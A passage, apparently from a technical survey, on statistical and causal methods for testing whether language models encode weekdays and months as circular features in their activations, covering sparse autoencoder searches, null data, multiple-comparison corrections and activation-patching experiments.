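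For dates, every rule except clusters scored well above these chance levels, but the circle beat the half-circle by 0.17, which is less than the difference between their chance scores. Subtracting each rule's own shuffled score would make the comparison fairer, but the paper reports shuffled scores only for the winning rules.

The comparison is also biased against clusters. Tiblias and colleagues projected onto three dimensions, which can fit at most four equidistant points. That is enough for the four seasons, where clusters scored highest, but not for 365 dates, so the low score for clusters on dates doesn't rule them out. Testing for clusters in the seven days of the week would need six dimensions.

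### A sharper pair of rivals

A half-circle and a straight line are convenient alternatives to a ring, but there is no particular reason to expect a model to form either exactly. The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues gives more realistic predictions for both open and closed sequences. If similarity falls by a constant factor q with each step, the squared distances between labels l steps apart are

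open: D² = A(1 − q^l)
closed: D² = B(1 − q^l)(1 − q^(n−l)),

where n is the number of labels. Each rule has one parameter for scale and one for shape, so neither needs a penalty for being more complex. When q is close to 1, they become the open and closed random walks. When q is close to 0, both become equidistant clusters.

The wrap-around test barely distinguishes an open curve from a closed one when similarity fades quickly. The closure ratio is always 1 on the closed curve. On the open curve for seven labels, it is 2.2 when q = 0.9, 1.4 when q = 0.5 and 1.1 when q = 0.2. The ratio is close to 1 at low q because Sunday can't be much further from Monday than Tuesday already is. A ratio near 1 is therefore good evidence for a ring only if distances also keep growing from neighbouring days to days three steps apart.

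The two rules also predict different waves. Waves on a ring complete a whole number of cycles, while the slowest wave in an open sequence completes between 0.5 and 1 cycle and the second completes between 1 and 1.43 cycles, depending on how quickly similarity fades.

Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of fading from word counts, not from the embeddings, which makes the comparison stricter. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched well, but the absolute sizes usually did not. The counts also did not follow the exponential rule for the similarity of each month with itself. This adds the same constant to every squared distance, so both rules should include a constant like k above.

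### Few labels, low power

We can turn the wrap-around test into a significance test by taking the ring as the null hypothesis. On a ring, each of the twelve gaps between neighbouring months is equally likely to be the widest, so the December–January gap is the widest with probability 1/12. However wide it is, the p-value can't fall below 0.083. For weekdays, the limit is 1/7. The test therefore can't reject a ring at the 0.05 level for either, so a failure to reject is not evidence of a ring.

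More prompts make each class mean more precise, but they don't change this limit, because there are still only twelve gaps and only one of them crosses the new year. It is more useful to report the closure ratio with a confidence interval and state which open curves the interval excludes. For example, an upper end of 1.3 rules out the half-circle and the open random walk, but not a fast-fading open curve.

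The date questions that Tiblias and colleagues tested include an extreme case of too few labels. Asking who had travelled in a warm or a cold month gave only two. Six of the seven rules got exactly the same score, because any shape can fit two points. The seventh, the circle, scored zero, probably because its rule places the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

Finer labels, such as the 365 dates of the year, add less than their number suggests. December 30 and 31 share the word "December", while December 31 and January 1 do not, so the gap at the new year is comparable only with the gaps at the ends of other months, and the limit is again 1/12. Karkada and colleagues avoided the shared words by treating each date, such as "January 1", as a single word when they built their embeddings. The 365 dates then followed the waves predicted for a closed loop.

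Llama-3.1-8B represents the hour as a second variable in a separate direction from the ring of weekdays, not as extra points on the ring. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first principal component mostly separated the hours, while the second and third contained the ring of days. The main axis for time was at 88° to the plane of the ring. Within that plane, changing the hour moved a day by at most 6.3°, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts.

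They also tried sentences that gave two possible days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed in line with one day or the other, rather than falling between them as one might expect if the ring were continuous. They moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre when the sentence favoured neither day. This supports seven clusters arranged in a ring, though the clusters for adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly.

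Testing more models shows whether a shape is general, but models trained on similar text are not independent. Two models might both have their widest gap between December and January. The combined p-value would then be 1/144 only if the causes of unevenness in the two rings were unrelated. A quirk of the text, such as the double meaning of "May", would probably affect both.

Layers are even less independent. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a ring in layer 14 will usually still be there in layer 15. Gupta and colleagues found calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28, which shows that the finding didn't depend on a lucky choice of layer, but the 27 layers are not separate confirmations. *Context Is King* swept all the layers and chose one three quarters of the way through, on a broad plateau where the imposed order fitted well. The exact choice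 mattered little in Gemma-31B, where that layer's rank correlation with the circular rule was 0.86 and the best layer's was 0.88. It mattered more in Qwen-27B, where the figures were 0.80 and 0.91.

Different cyclic concepts are closer to real replications. If days, months and the 24 hours of the clock formed three independent rings, the chance of the wrap-around gap being the widest in all three would be 1/7 × 1/12 × 1/24, or about 0.0005. Randomly scrambled orders also help, because each scramble puts a different pair of days at the ends. With three scrambles, the lowest possible p-value falls to 1/343. But the prompt imposes these orders, so tests on them can't establish whether the ordinary week forms a closed ring.

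## Searching for circles without labels

Most of the methods so far start from a concept that someone already suspects is cyclic, such as the days of the week. A search without labels could find circles that nobody thought to look for, but it involves testing thousands of candidates, so some will look circular by chance.

### From a dictionary of directions to a plane

Engels and colleagues found their weekday and month circles with the best-known search of this kind. It starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z = ReLU(Ex), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as Dz. The columns of D are directions in activation space, called dictionary elements. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each non-zero entry in z, so only a few elements are active for any one token.

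An SAE should represent a circular feature with many dictionary elements that point at different parts of the circle, with only a few active at a time. Two elements are enough to span the circle's plane, but the SAE would then have to use both for nearly every point, which the penalty discourages. With many elements, neighbouring ones point in similar directions, so grouping elements by the angle between them should collect the whole circle into one cluster.

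Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 elements, and clustering recovered the two planes almost exactly. They then divided about 25,000 SAE elements from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, whose SAEs had 65,536 elements per layer, they linked each element to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated the remaining connected groups, about 2,700 in total, as clusters.

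For each cluster, they ran a large body of text through the SAE and rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's elements, dropping tokens that activated none of those elements. The rebuilt activations leave out everything else the model represents about a token, and PCA on them gives the planes to inspect.

In GPT-2, the circles were usually clearest on the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the overall shape was closer to a cone. An open sequence also forms a loop on its second and third components, so the evidence for a circle depends on the first component being intensity and not position in the week.

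The Mistral plots included points that a search with seven or twelve labels would have missed. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

### Two scores for irreducibility

A two-dimensional cloud of points may just be two one-dimensional features plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions. The first is that a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. The second is that the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole feature. An example is a feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog. All other features are irreducible.

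Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so they turned each into a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and is zero if the two are independent. For each of 1,000 angles, Engels and colleagues estimated it by dividing the plane into a 40-by-40 grid and counting the points in each cell.

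The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all directions v and offsets c.

The search for the best band used gradient descent, with ε set to 0.1. A high separability index S and a low mixture index M both suggest that a feature is irreducible, so clusters were ranked by S(1 − M).

On a ring, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, whichever way the axes point, so the separability index is high. The thin band that contains the most points lies along the ring's edge and holds about 22 percent of them. The coordinates of a round Gaussian blob are independent at every angle, and those of an oval one are independent along its own axes, so both blobs have a separability index of zero. A one-hot code for the days of the week gives each day its own perpendicular direction. Points for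 the other six days are at zero along Monday's direction, so a very thin band contains 6/7 of the points, or 86 percent.

These are approximate scores for several shapes in a plane, calculated for their grid with unlimited data:

| Shape | Separability (bits) | Mixture index | S × (1 − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, evenly filled | 2.5 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| Half-circle arc, evenly filled | 2.5 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
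| Seven exact points on a ring | 2.0 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| One-hot code with three values | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Gaussian blob | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The arc scores nearly as high as the ring and higher than seven points on a ring, so a high score is not evidence that a curve closes. The scores also don't depend on the labels, so the days of the week would score the same in scrambled order as in calendar order.

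Measuring the scores in a plane can also make a one-hot code look like a ring. A one-hot code for seven days is clearly reducible in the full space, but its seven points are equidistant, so they form a regular heptagon when projected onto a suitable plane. In that plane, the code would score 1.4, the same as a real ring of seven points.

The mutual information estimate is also biased upward when there are few points, because a sparsely filled grid looks like dependence. A Gaussian blob would score about 0.1 bits instead of zero with 10,000 points, and about 0.7 bits with 1,000. Clusters that are active on fewer tokens therefore tend to get higher scores, and a fair comparison needs null data with the same number of points.

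### Where the known circles ranked

Engels and colleagues scored each GPT-2 cluster on up to four planes, formed by components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and averaged the scores. Of the 1,000 clusters, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Engels and colleagues also ranked the clusters on each of the two indices separately and combined the ranks, which put days, months and years at 8th, 105th and 12th.

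If someone had named three clusters in advance and the scores were random, all three would land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, and in the top 105 about once in 900. But Engels and colleagues had already picked these clusters by eye because they looked circular. The ranks show that the scores agree fairly well with human judgement about shape, which is useful for automating a search. They are weaker evidence that the shapes are real, since the scores were computed from the same points that people had looked at.

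The scores come without p-values, and the top of the list includes clusters for the word "such" and the letter "B". Without null data, we can't tell whether a score that ranks 9th is unusually high or whether 1,000 shapeless clusters would usually produce nine scores as high.

The order of the labels is better evidence. The search never used the calendar, so the chance that seven randomly arranged days appear in calendar order is still 1/360 in any one plane, or about 0.011 after allowing for a choice among four planes. For months, the corresponding chance is 4 in almost 20 million, which would remain tiny even after multiplying by the number of clusters. Selecting clusters by shape therefore can't explain why the months are in order, although an open arc would also put them in order.

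### Do sparse autoencoders keep curved features together?

Clustering can find a circle only if the dictionary elements that represent it end up in the same cluster. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In the ideal case, which they call "capture", a small fixed group of elements spans the whole curved shape and is active for every point on it. Elements can also each cover a different stretch, like tiles. In the worst case, which they call "dilution", many elements cover overlapping stretches and no small group accounts for the shape.

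One experiment used artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with only a few present in each data point. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) captured the shapes best when allowed about four elements per data point. With more elements, the shapes became diluted.

Real activations also looked diluted. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many elements they needed to reconstruct each concept. Accuracy kept improving as they added elements well beyond the number of dimensions the concept's shape occupied. For weekdays, individual elements responded to particular days, and for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

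Clustering by angle can fail because elements that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. In a compact group that spans a plane, the elements may even be perpendicular to each other. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine elements, three each for colours, days and temperature. Neither the cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues used nor ordinary correlation between activation strengths separated the three concepts.

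A measure based on which elements are active together worked much better. It comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If sᵢ is +1 when element i is active and −1 when it is not, the model is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).

Each hᵢ accounts for how often an element is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two elements after allowing for all the others. Elements for Monday and Thursday might point in different directions and rarely be active together, but a strongly negative J would still connect them. Grouping elements by strong links of either sign recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

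A test on nine elements is small, and Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of recovery as possible but unreliable. Strong negative links also connect mutually exclusive alternatives, even unordered ones such as breeds of dog, so a group found this way is only a candidate circle and its shape still needs testing.

Their results may help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few circles. They reported only the days, months and years among the roughly 500 clusters they inspected in GPT-2, and only the days and months among roughly 2,000 in Mistral. They could not tell whether such features are rare or clustering had missed them. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no other circles.

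Other methods do not use dictionaries. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) learns a rotation that divides the whole space into small subspaces, then merges any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold. This applies the independence condition directly, without first finding individual directions.

A compromise is to supply the labels but not the shape. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looks for curved features that overlap with other information in the same activations. Where a circular probe has a fixed target, Modell's probe learns the target as well. It looks for a function f of the label z, and a linear map of the activation x, that minimise

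Σ (f(z) − w·x − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The function must have mean zero and variance one so that it can't shrink to nothing. After finding the most predictable function, the probe finds the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Together, the functions trace out the shape.

Modell tested this in Llama 2-7B on the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, fitting the probe on half of them and testing it on the other half. The most predictable function was almost the same as the year, and the probe could also read several others from the activations. Together, the functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

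The probe hasn't been tried on a cyclic concept, but it would suit one because it doesn't assume that the ends meet. With seven days and no smoothness penalty, a function can be any list of seven numbers. If the scatter is equal in all directions, a flat ring should then give two predictable functions, and equidistant clusters should give six equally predictable ones. For longer sequences, the penalty on f″ favours slow functions, so slow waves among the first few results would be no more surprising than in PCA. Modell warns that the method may need tens of thousands of examples.

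### Null data and what each kind preserves

To calibrate a score such as S × (1 − M), we can compare it with the scores of null data. The meaning of the result depends on what the null data have in common with the real data:

| Null data | What they keep | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of points and dimensions | Any structure at all, including unequal variances |
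| Covariance-matched Gaussian | Mean, variances and correlations | Structure that a Gaussian cannot have |
| Permuted coordinates | The distribution of each coordinate | Some dependence between coordinates |
| Clusters with random centres | Number, size and scatter of the clusters | An unusual arrangement of the clusters |
| Retraining on shuffled text | Word frequencies and the training method | Structure learned from context |

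The isotropic Gaussian is the easiest null to reject, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The covariance-matched Gaussian reproduces these differences in variance. To sample from it, we compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations, find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and draw points μ + Lε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The null data have the same principal components as the real data, apart from sampling error. If the real data form a round ring in the top two components, the null data form a round blob there.

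Permuting coordinates means shuffling the values in each column of the data separately. If the columns are the two coordinates in a plane, shuffling makes them independent, which is the property the separability index measures. But the index is a minimum over all rotations, so it has to be recomputed in full on the shuffled data.

None of these three nulls contains clusters, yet tight clusters are the most plausible alternative to a ring of weekdays. To build a stricter null, we subtract each day's mean from its activations, draw seven new centres from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real ones, and add the remaining scatter to the new centres. The null data are then as tightly clustered as the real data, but the clusters are in random positions.

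Random clusters can look fairly ring-like. Seven random angles leave no gap of 90° or more about 7 percent of the time, and twelve random angles about half the time. A convincing ring also needs nearly equal radii and, if the labels are known, the right order. Ruling out an open arc requires null data generated from arcs, as it does with persistent homology.

Retraining a model on shuffled text tests whether a structure depends on the contexts in which words appear. Shuffling removes those contexts but keeps the word frequencies and training method the same. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the ring of months comes from the way the seasons affect the use of other words, so shuffling should destroy it. The Fourier spikes for numbers should survive, since they persisted when Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one.

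Retraining a large language model on shuffled text would be extremely expensive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends cheaper comparisons, such as a network of the same design with random weights, the trained network with only some layers reset, or an early training checkpoint. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which a dead salmon's brain appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis had not corrected for the number of tests.

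### What matched nulls revealed about word embeddings

Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, applied most of these nulls to two well-known sets of word embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec. The paper does not test for rings, but it shows how much the choice of null can change a conclusion. Quigley took 2,000 words from each set, scaled every vector to length 1, and compared several geometric statistics with their averages over ten covariance-matched Gaussian samples:

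| Statistic | GloVe | Its null | Word2Vec | Its null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | 25.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| Hyperbolicity ratio | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.100 |

Local dimension estimates the number of directions in which points spread out around a typical word. Ollivier–Ricci curvature measures neighbourhood overlap, which is high when nearby words share many neighbours. Researchers often take a low hyperbolicity ratio as a sign of a tree-like hierarchy.

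Quigley expresses each difference in standard deviations of the null:

σ = (real value − null mean) / null standard deviation.

For local dimension, σ was −118 for GloVe and −125 for Word2Vec. For overlap, it was +45 and +146. Both statistics are therefore far from what the covariance alone would produce. For the hyperbolicity ratio, σ was only −1.3 and −2.0. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance has a ratio almost as low, so the low raw values are weak evidence of a hierarchy.

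The isotropic null would have hidden this distinction for GloVe, since every statistic differed from it by more than three standard deviations.

Quigley used a threshold of 3, which is only a convention. With ten null samples, a p-value based on ranks can't fall below 1/11, so the method uses the standard deviation instead and assumes that it is well estimated. The method also leaves out variation between samples of words. A second sample of GloVe words gave results about three null standard deviations from the first, so Quigley treats anything below about 7 as provisional.

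To find out where the structure came from, Quigley trained new embeddings on 500 million words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies. With skip-gram, the method behind Word2Vec, the local dimension was 33.8 below its null on the real text and 4.6 below on the shuffled text. Shuffling removed 87 percent of the difference, which suggests that most of it depends on which words occur together.

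Neighbourhood overlap, by contrast, exceeded its null by 0.101 on the real text and by 0.092 on the shuffled text, so 91 percent of the excess remained after shuffling removed all context. In the shuffled embeddings, the overlap came from a few "hub" words that were neighbours of many others. The real embeddings had few hubs, so Quigley concludes that the source of their overlap is still unknown, despite a very large σ against a Gaussian null.

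### Beating a Gaussian is not finding a ring

A covariance-matched Gaussian shares only its mean and covariance with the real data. Rings, arcs, separate clusters and a single blob with unusually many distant points can all score higher than it. Rejecting the Gaussian null is evidence that the data are non-Gaussian, but the table of scores above shows that this does little to narrow down the shape.

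A test that fails to distinguish the data from a Gaussian is also inconclusive. Projection pursuit is the search for low-dimensional projections of data that look interesting, which usually means non-Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that, under mild conditions, most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian even when the data contain structure. A ring could therefore be invisible in almost every projection.

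Searching for the best projection creates the opposite problem, because it can find a shape in pure noise. According to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), all low-dimensional projections of Gaussian noise look Gaussian if the points vastly outnumber the dimensions, but otherwise some do not. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a 2018 result that one can find directions in such noise that imitate a shape chosen beforehand.

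Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a search over planes can find circles in noise even with a few hundred prompts. The 49 weekday prompts from the section on probes are an extreme case, because in 4,096 dimensions some plane would show 49 points of pure noise as a perfect circle. Looking only at the top five principal components, as Engels and colleagues did, protects well against this because it leaves far fewer planes to choose from. Null data should go through the same search, since a score from the best of many planes isn't comparable with a score from one random plane.

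### Four thousand looks

The GPT-2 search produced 1,000 clusters with up to four planes each, or about 4,000 planes. If none contained a circle, about 200 would still pass a test at the 5 percent level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the same effect in an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. It tested every combination of layer and principal component for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and some combinations were nominally significant.

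Engels and colleagues looked at thousands of PCA panels and picked out the interesting ones. This is harder to correct for than 4,000 significance tests would be, because nobody knows how often people see a circle in noise. One way to measure this is to hide each real plot among 19 plots of null data and ask someone who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out. Under the null hypothesis, they would pick the real plot with probability 1 in 20.

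The simplest formal correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 4,000 planes, the threshold becomes 0.05/4,000, or 0.0000125. As with persistence p-values, the smallest p-value that S shuffles can give is 1/(S + 1), so each plane needs about 80,000 shuffles. The whole search would need about 320 million shuffles, and each shuffle requires computing mutual information at 1,000 angles.

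Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported results, is less strict. At a rate of 10 percent, about one in ten reported results is expected to be false. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the chosen rate, and reports the first k results. If 100 of the 4,000 planes contained clear circles, the threshold at q = 0.1 would be 0.0025, and 399 shuffles per plane would be enough. If only three did, the threshold would be 0.000075, and each plane would need more than 13,000 shuffles. The procedure therefore saves little computation if real circles are as rare as they seem to be.

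*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced another way to control this rate. The method gives each real variable an artificial copy, or "knockoff", that has the same correlations with the other variables but no link of its own to the outcome. A variable counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy by a sufficient margin. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to the 512 most active SAE features in one layer of a small language model. At a target rate of 10 percent, it selected 129 of them as linked to the sentiment of film reviews.

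A feature can miss the threshold for lack of data, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. The guarantee for the 129 features depends on how well a Gaussian describes SAE features, which are zero most of the time. The method also needs an outcome to predict, such as sentiment, so it can't be applied directly to a search for shapes without labels.

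A second remedy is to search and test on separate data. Researchers could find clusters and planes using one set of texts, write down the few that look circular, and test only those on new texts. With three candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, and 59 shuffles per candidate are enough to reach it. Each candidate's plane has to stay fixed, because choosing it again on the new texts would mean searching and testing on the same data.

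Testing a circle on new texts guards against noise in the sample but not against coincidences in the model. If a network happens to place seven unrelated clusters around a circle, they will be in the same places for every new text. Checking for such a coincidence requires either a prediction that the search didn't use, such as calendar order, or another network. The weekday and month circles pass both tests, since the days and months are in calendar order and the circles also appear in Mistral, although the two models are not fully independent.

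The most thorough remedy is to repeat the entire search on null data. Each repetition clusters the null data, computes all the planes, scores them and records only the highest score. If the best real score is higher than the best score from each of 19 null searches, its p-value is 1/20, which accounts for the search over 4,000 planes. This takes 76,000 plane scores instead of 320 million. It also accounts for dependence between planes that share a component, which Bonferroni's correction does not.

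Repeating the search properly includes retraining the SAE, because the SAE itself may create structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Engels and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one graphics card to train their SAEs for Mistral, so 19 repetitions would take about four weeks on the same card.

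## Testing whether the network uses the circle

A network could arrange the weekdays in a circle without using the circle to produce its answers. To test whether it does use it, researchers change an activation partway through a run and compare the output with a prediction made beforehand. For example, they run the prompt "Two days from Monday is", pause at one layer, replace the angle for Monday with the angle for Thursday, and let the remaining layers finish. If the network uses that angle to compute its answer, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

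### Turning Monday into Thursday

Engels and colleagues tried this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the 49 weekday and 144 month prompts from the section on probes. Without any intervention, Mistral answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, so having the circles doesn't guarantee that a model can do this arithmetic.

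For each prompt, they substituted every other day or month in turn, which made 294 weekday experiments and 1,584 month experiments. If k′ is the new day, the new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(k′) − PWx̄).

Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, and W and P are the projection and the circular probe from the earlier section. The pseudoinverse P⁺ turns a point in the plane of the circle back into a change in the activation. The formula sets everything outside this plane to its average so that other traces of the original day can't interfere. It uses only the new day's position on the ideal circle, not an activation from a prompt about that day.

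They measured the difference between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one, and compared the effect of changing the circle with three baselines. One replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, which should give the largest possible effect. Another replaced only the top five principal components, and the third replaced the whole activation with the average. In early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing everything, and usually more than replacing the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

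The circular intervention's advantage over the five-component baseline is hard to interpret, because the baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged. Traces of the original day could therefore still influence the answer, whereas the circular intervention averaged them out. The error bars are also probably too narrow, because they were computed as if the 294 weekday results were independent, but those results come from 49 prompts about seven days.

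A useful extra control would be to fit a circle with the days in the wrong order. If the days were seven equidistant clusters, a probe could fit that circle too, and the point it assigned to Thursday would still be closer to the Thursday cluster than to any other, so the network would probably still answer "Saturday". The experiment is good evidence that the models read the day from this plane, but it doesn't establish that they use the order of the days around it, since a model that had memorised a separate answer for every day and duration could also pass.

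Engels and colleagues also set the activation to points that no prompt would produce. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the radius of the circle, and recorded which day got the highest score. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. Because they recorded only the highest-scoring day, the results can't show whether the scores change gradually or abruptly between two days.

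### August as the number eight

*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by treating August as 8, adding six to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. If a model stores months as angles, it could instead rotate August halfway round the circle.

Feucht and colleagues first located the calculation using distributed alignment search. This method adjusts a small subspace of the activations until copying its contents from one prompt to another changes the answer as predicted. For instance, copying the input month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

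At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the input month gave the predicted answer for 93 percent of test pairs, and copying the number of months did so for 98 percent. Just after this MLP, the success rate for copying the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could copy the answer instead. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The same change occurred at layer 18 for days, hours and ordinary addition.

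Next, they copied the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model output 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of output, the model gave the predicted number more than 60 percent of the time, and the copying never made a month more likely. Month questions that sum to 3 and to 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers. Both sums have the same position on a circle of twelve months, so this is strong evidence that the subspace encodes an ordinary sum.

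Copying activations in the other direction, from addition prompts into month questions, also worked. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with February, and copying into month questions succeeded about as often as the model normally answers them correctly. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. Many of its mistakes therefore happen when it converts the sum into a month.

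### Fourier features and 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues trained Fourier probes only on addition, then applied them to the other tasks to see how the model represents the sum. At layer 18, they found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 for months, days and hours too. They then steered the answer by changing the angle on each circle to 2πn′/T, where n′ is the new sum and T is the period. They used periods 2, 5 and 10 for days, and also used 20 and 50 for months and hours.

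On average, steering moved the answers to the predicted values, but the circles had to be ten times their natural size. The results also varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". At natural size, these features may not be enough to determine the answer.

Removing neurons doesn't involve such exaggerated activations. They identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2 percent of the total, whose output lies largely in the answer subspace for addition. They chose the cutoff by eye, but then tested the neurons by setting them to zero, and separately by setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero. These are the model's accuracies, with durations limited to one full cycle for the cyclic tasks:

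| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Keeping only the 28 is a demanding test, because it removes thousands of neurons and accuracy still barely falls for days and months.

The neurons form groups, each with its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2, the last digit of 22. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gives less probability to the correct month and more to the months next to it.

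The evidence for days is less clear because the model has no obvious numbering for them. Copying between tasks worked best with Monday as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing results, so a good match is weaker evidence than it is for months. They acknowledge that this is messy and rely on the effect of removing the neurons, which doesn't depend on any numbering.

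The model also makes more mistakes when the answer crosses the end of the cycle. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68 percent when the sum was between 12 and 24. If the model rotated around a circle, crossing the end of the year should not make a question harder. However, larger sums also tend to involve longer durations. Llama 3 8B also got 143 of 144 month questions right with the prompts of Engels and colleagues, so the errors may depend on the wording or the version of the model.

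Feucht and colleagues caution that they studied one model, three cyclic concepts and only questions that count forwards. They also didn't work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

### How far the two results conflict

Most of the evidence from the two papers is compatible, because it concerns different tokens and layers. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token for the day or month, before the model copied that information to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found a circle at that token too. The base-10 sum appears later, at the last token. A model could convert the angle for "August" to the number 8 and then add.

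The papers also roughly agree on the layers where a circle for the answer appears. Engels and colleagues found one in Mistral at the last token in layer 25. Feucht and colleagues found one in Llama-3.1-8B from layers 22 to 25, after the model has already computed the sum.

Researchers disagree about what the circle is for. Engels and colleagues call the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, and suggest that the models might add angles the way small networks trained on modular addition do. They didn't test that suggestion with an intervention on the answer. The copying experiments are good evidence against it for Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has run those experiments on Mistral, so it might work differently.

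The failure to find an answer circle at layer 18 is weaker evidence than the copying, because the circle may lie outside the top five principal components. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the answer circle at layer 25 only after subtracting everything that depended on just the starting day or just the duration.

### Moving a day towards its neighbour

Even if a network reads the day from an angle, the positions between neighbouring days on the circle might mean nothing. Engels and colleagues noted that these gaps were mostly empty in their circles, so they tried to fill them by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the days. Activations for the early phrases shifted towards the previous day, and those for the late phrases shifted towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar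 effects. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3°, as mentioned earlier. If the space between neighboring days represented 24 hours, times near midnight should move a day by about 26°, which is roughly half the gap of 44° to 60° between days.

Irrelevant phrases of the same length caused similar shifts. The original test had no such control, so it couldn't separate the effect of time from the effect of adding any two words. But early and late times consistently moved the days in opposite directions, so the angle may contain a little information about time.

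To test whether the model uses that information, Gupta and colleagues changed the angle and measured the hour the model predicted. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards that of a neighbouring day. If the ring tracked time, moving halfway would shift the prediction by about 12 hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

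A null result like this could simply mean that the prompts can't detect a change in time. The researchers therefore compared three changes of equal size:

| Change to the activation | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
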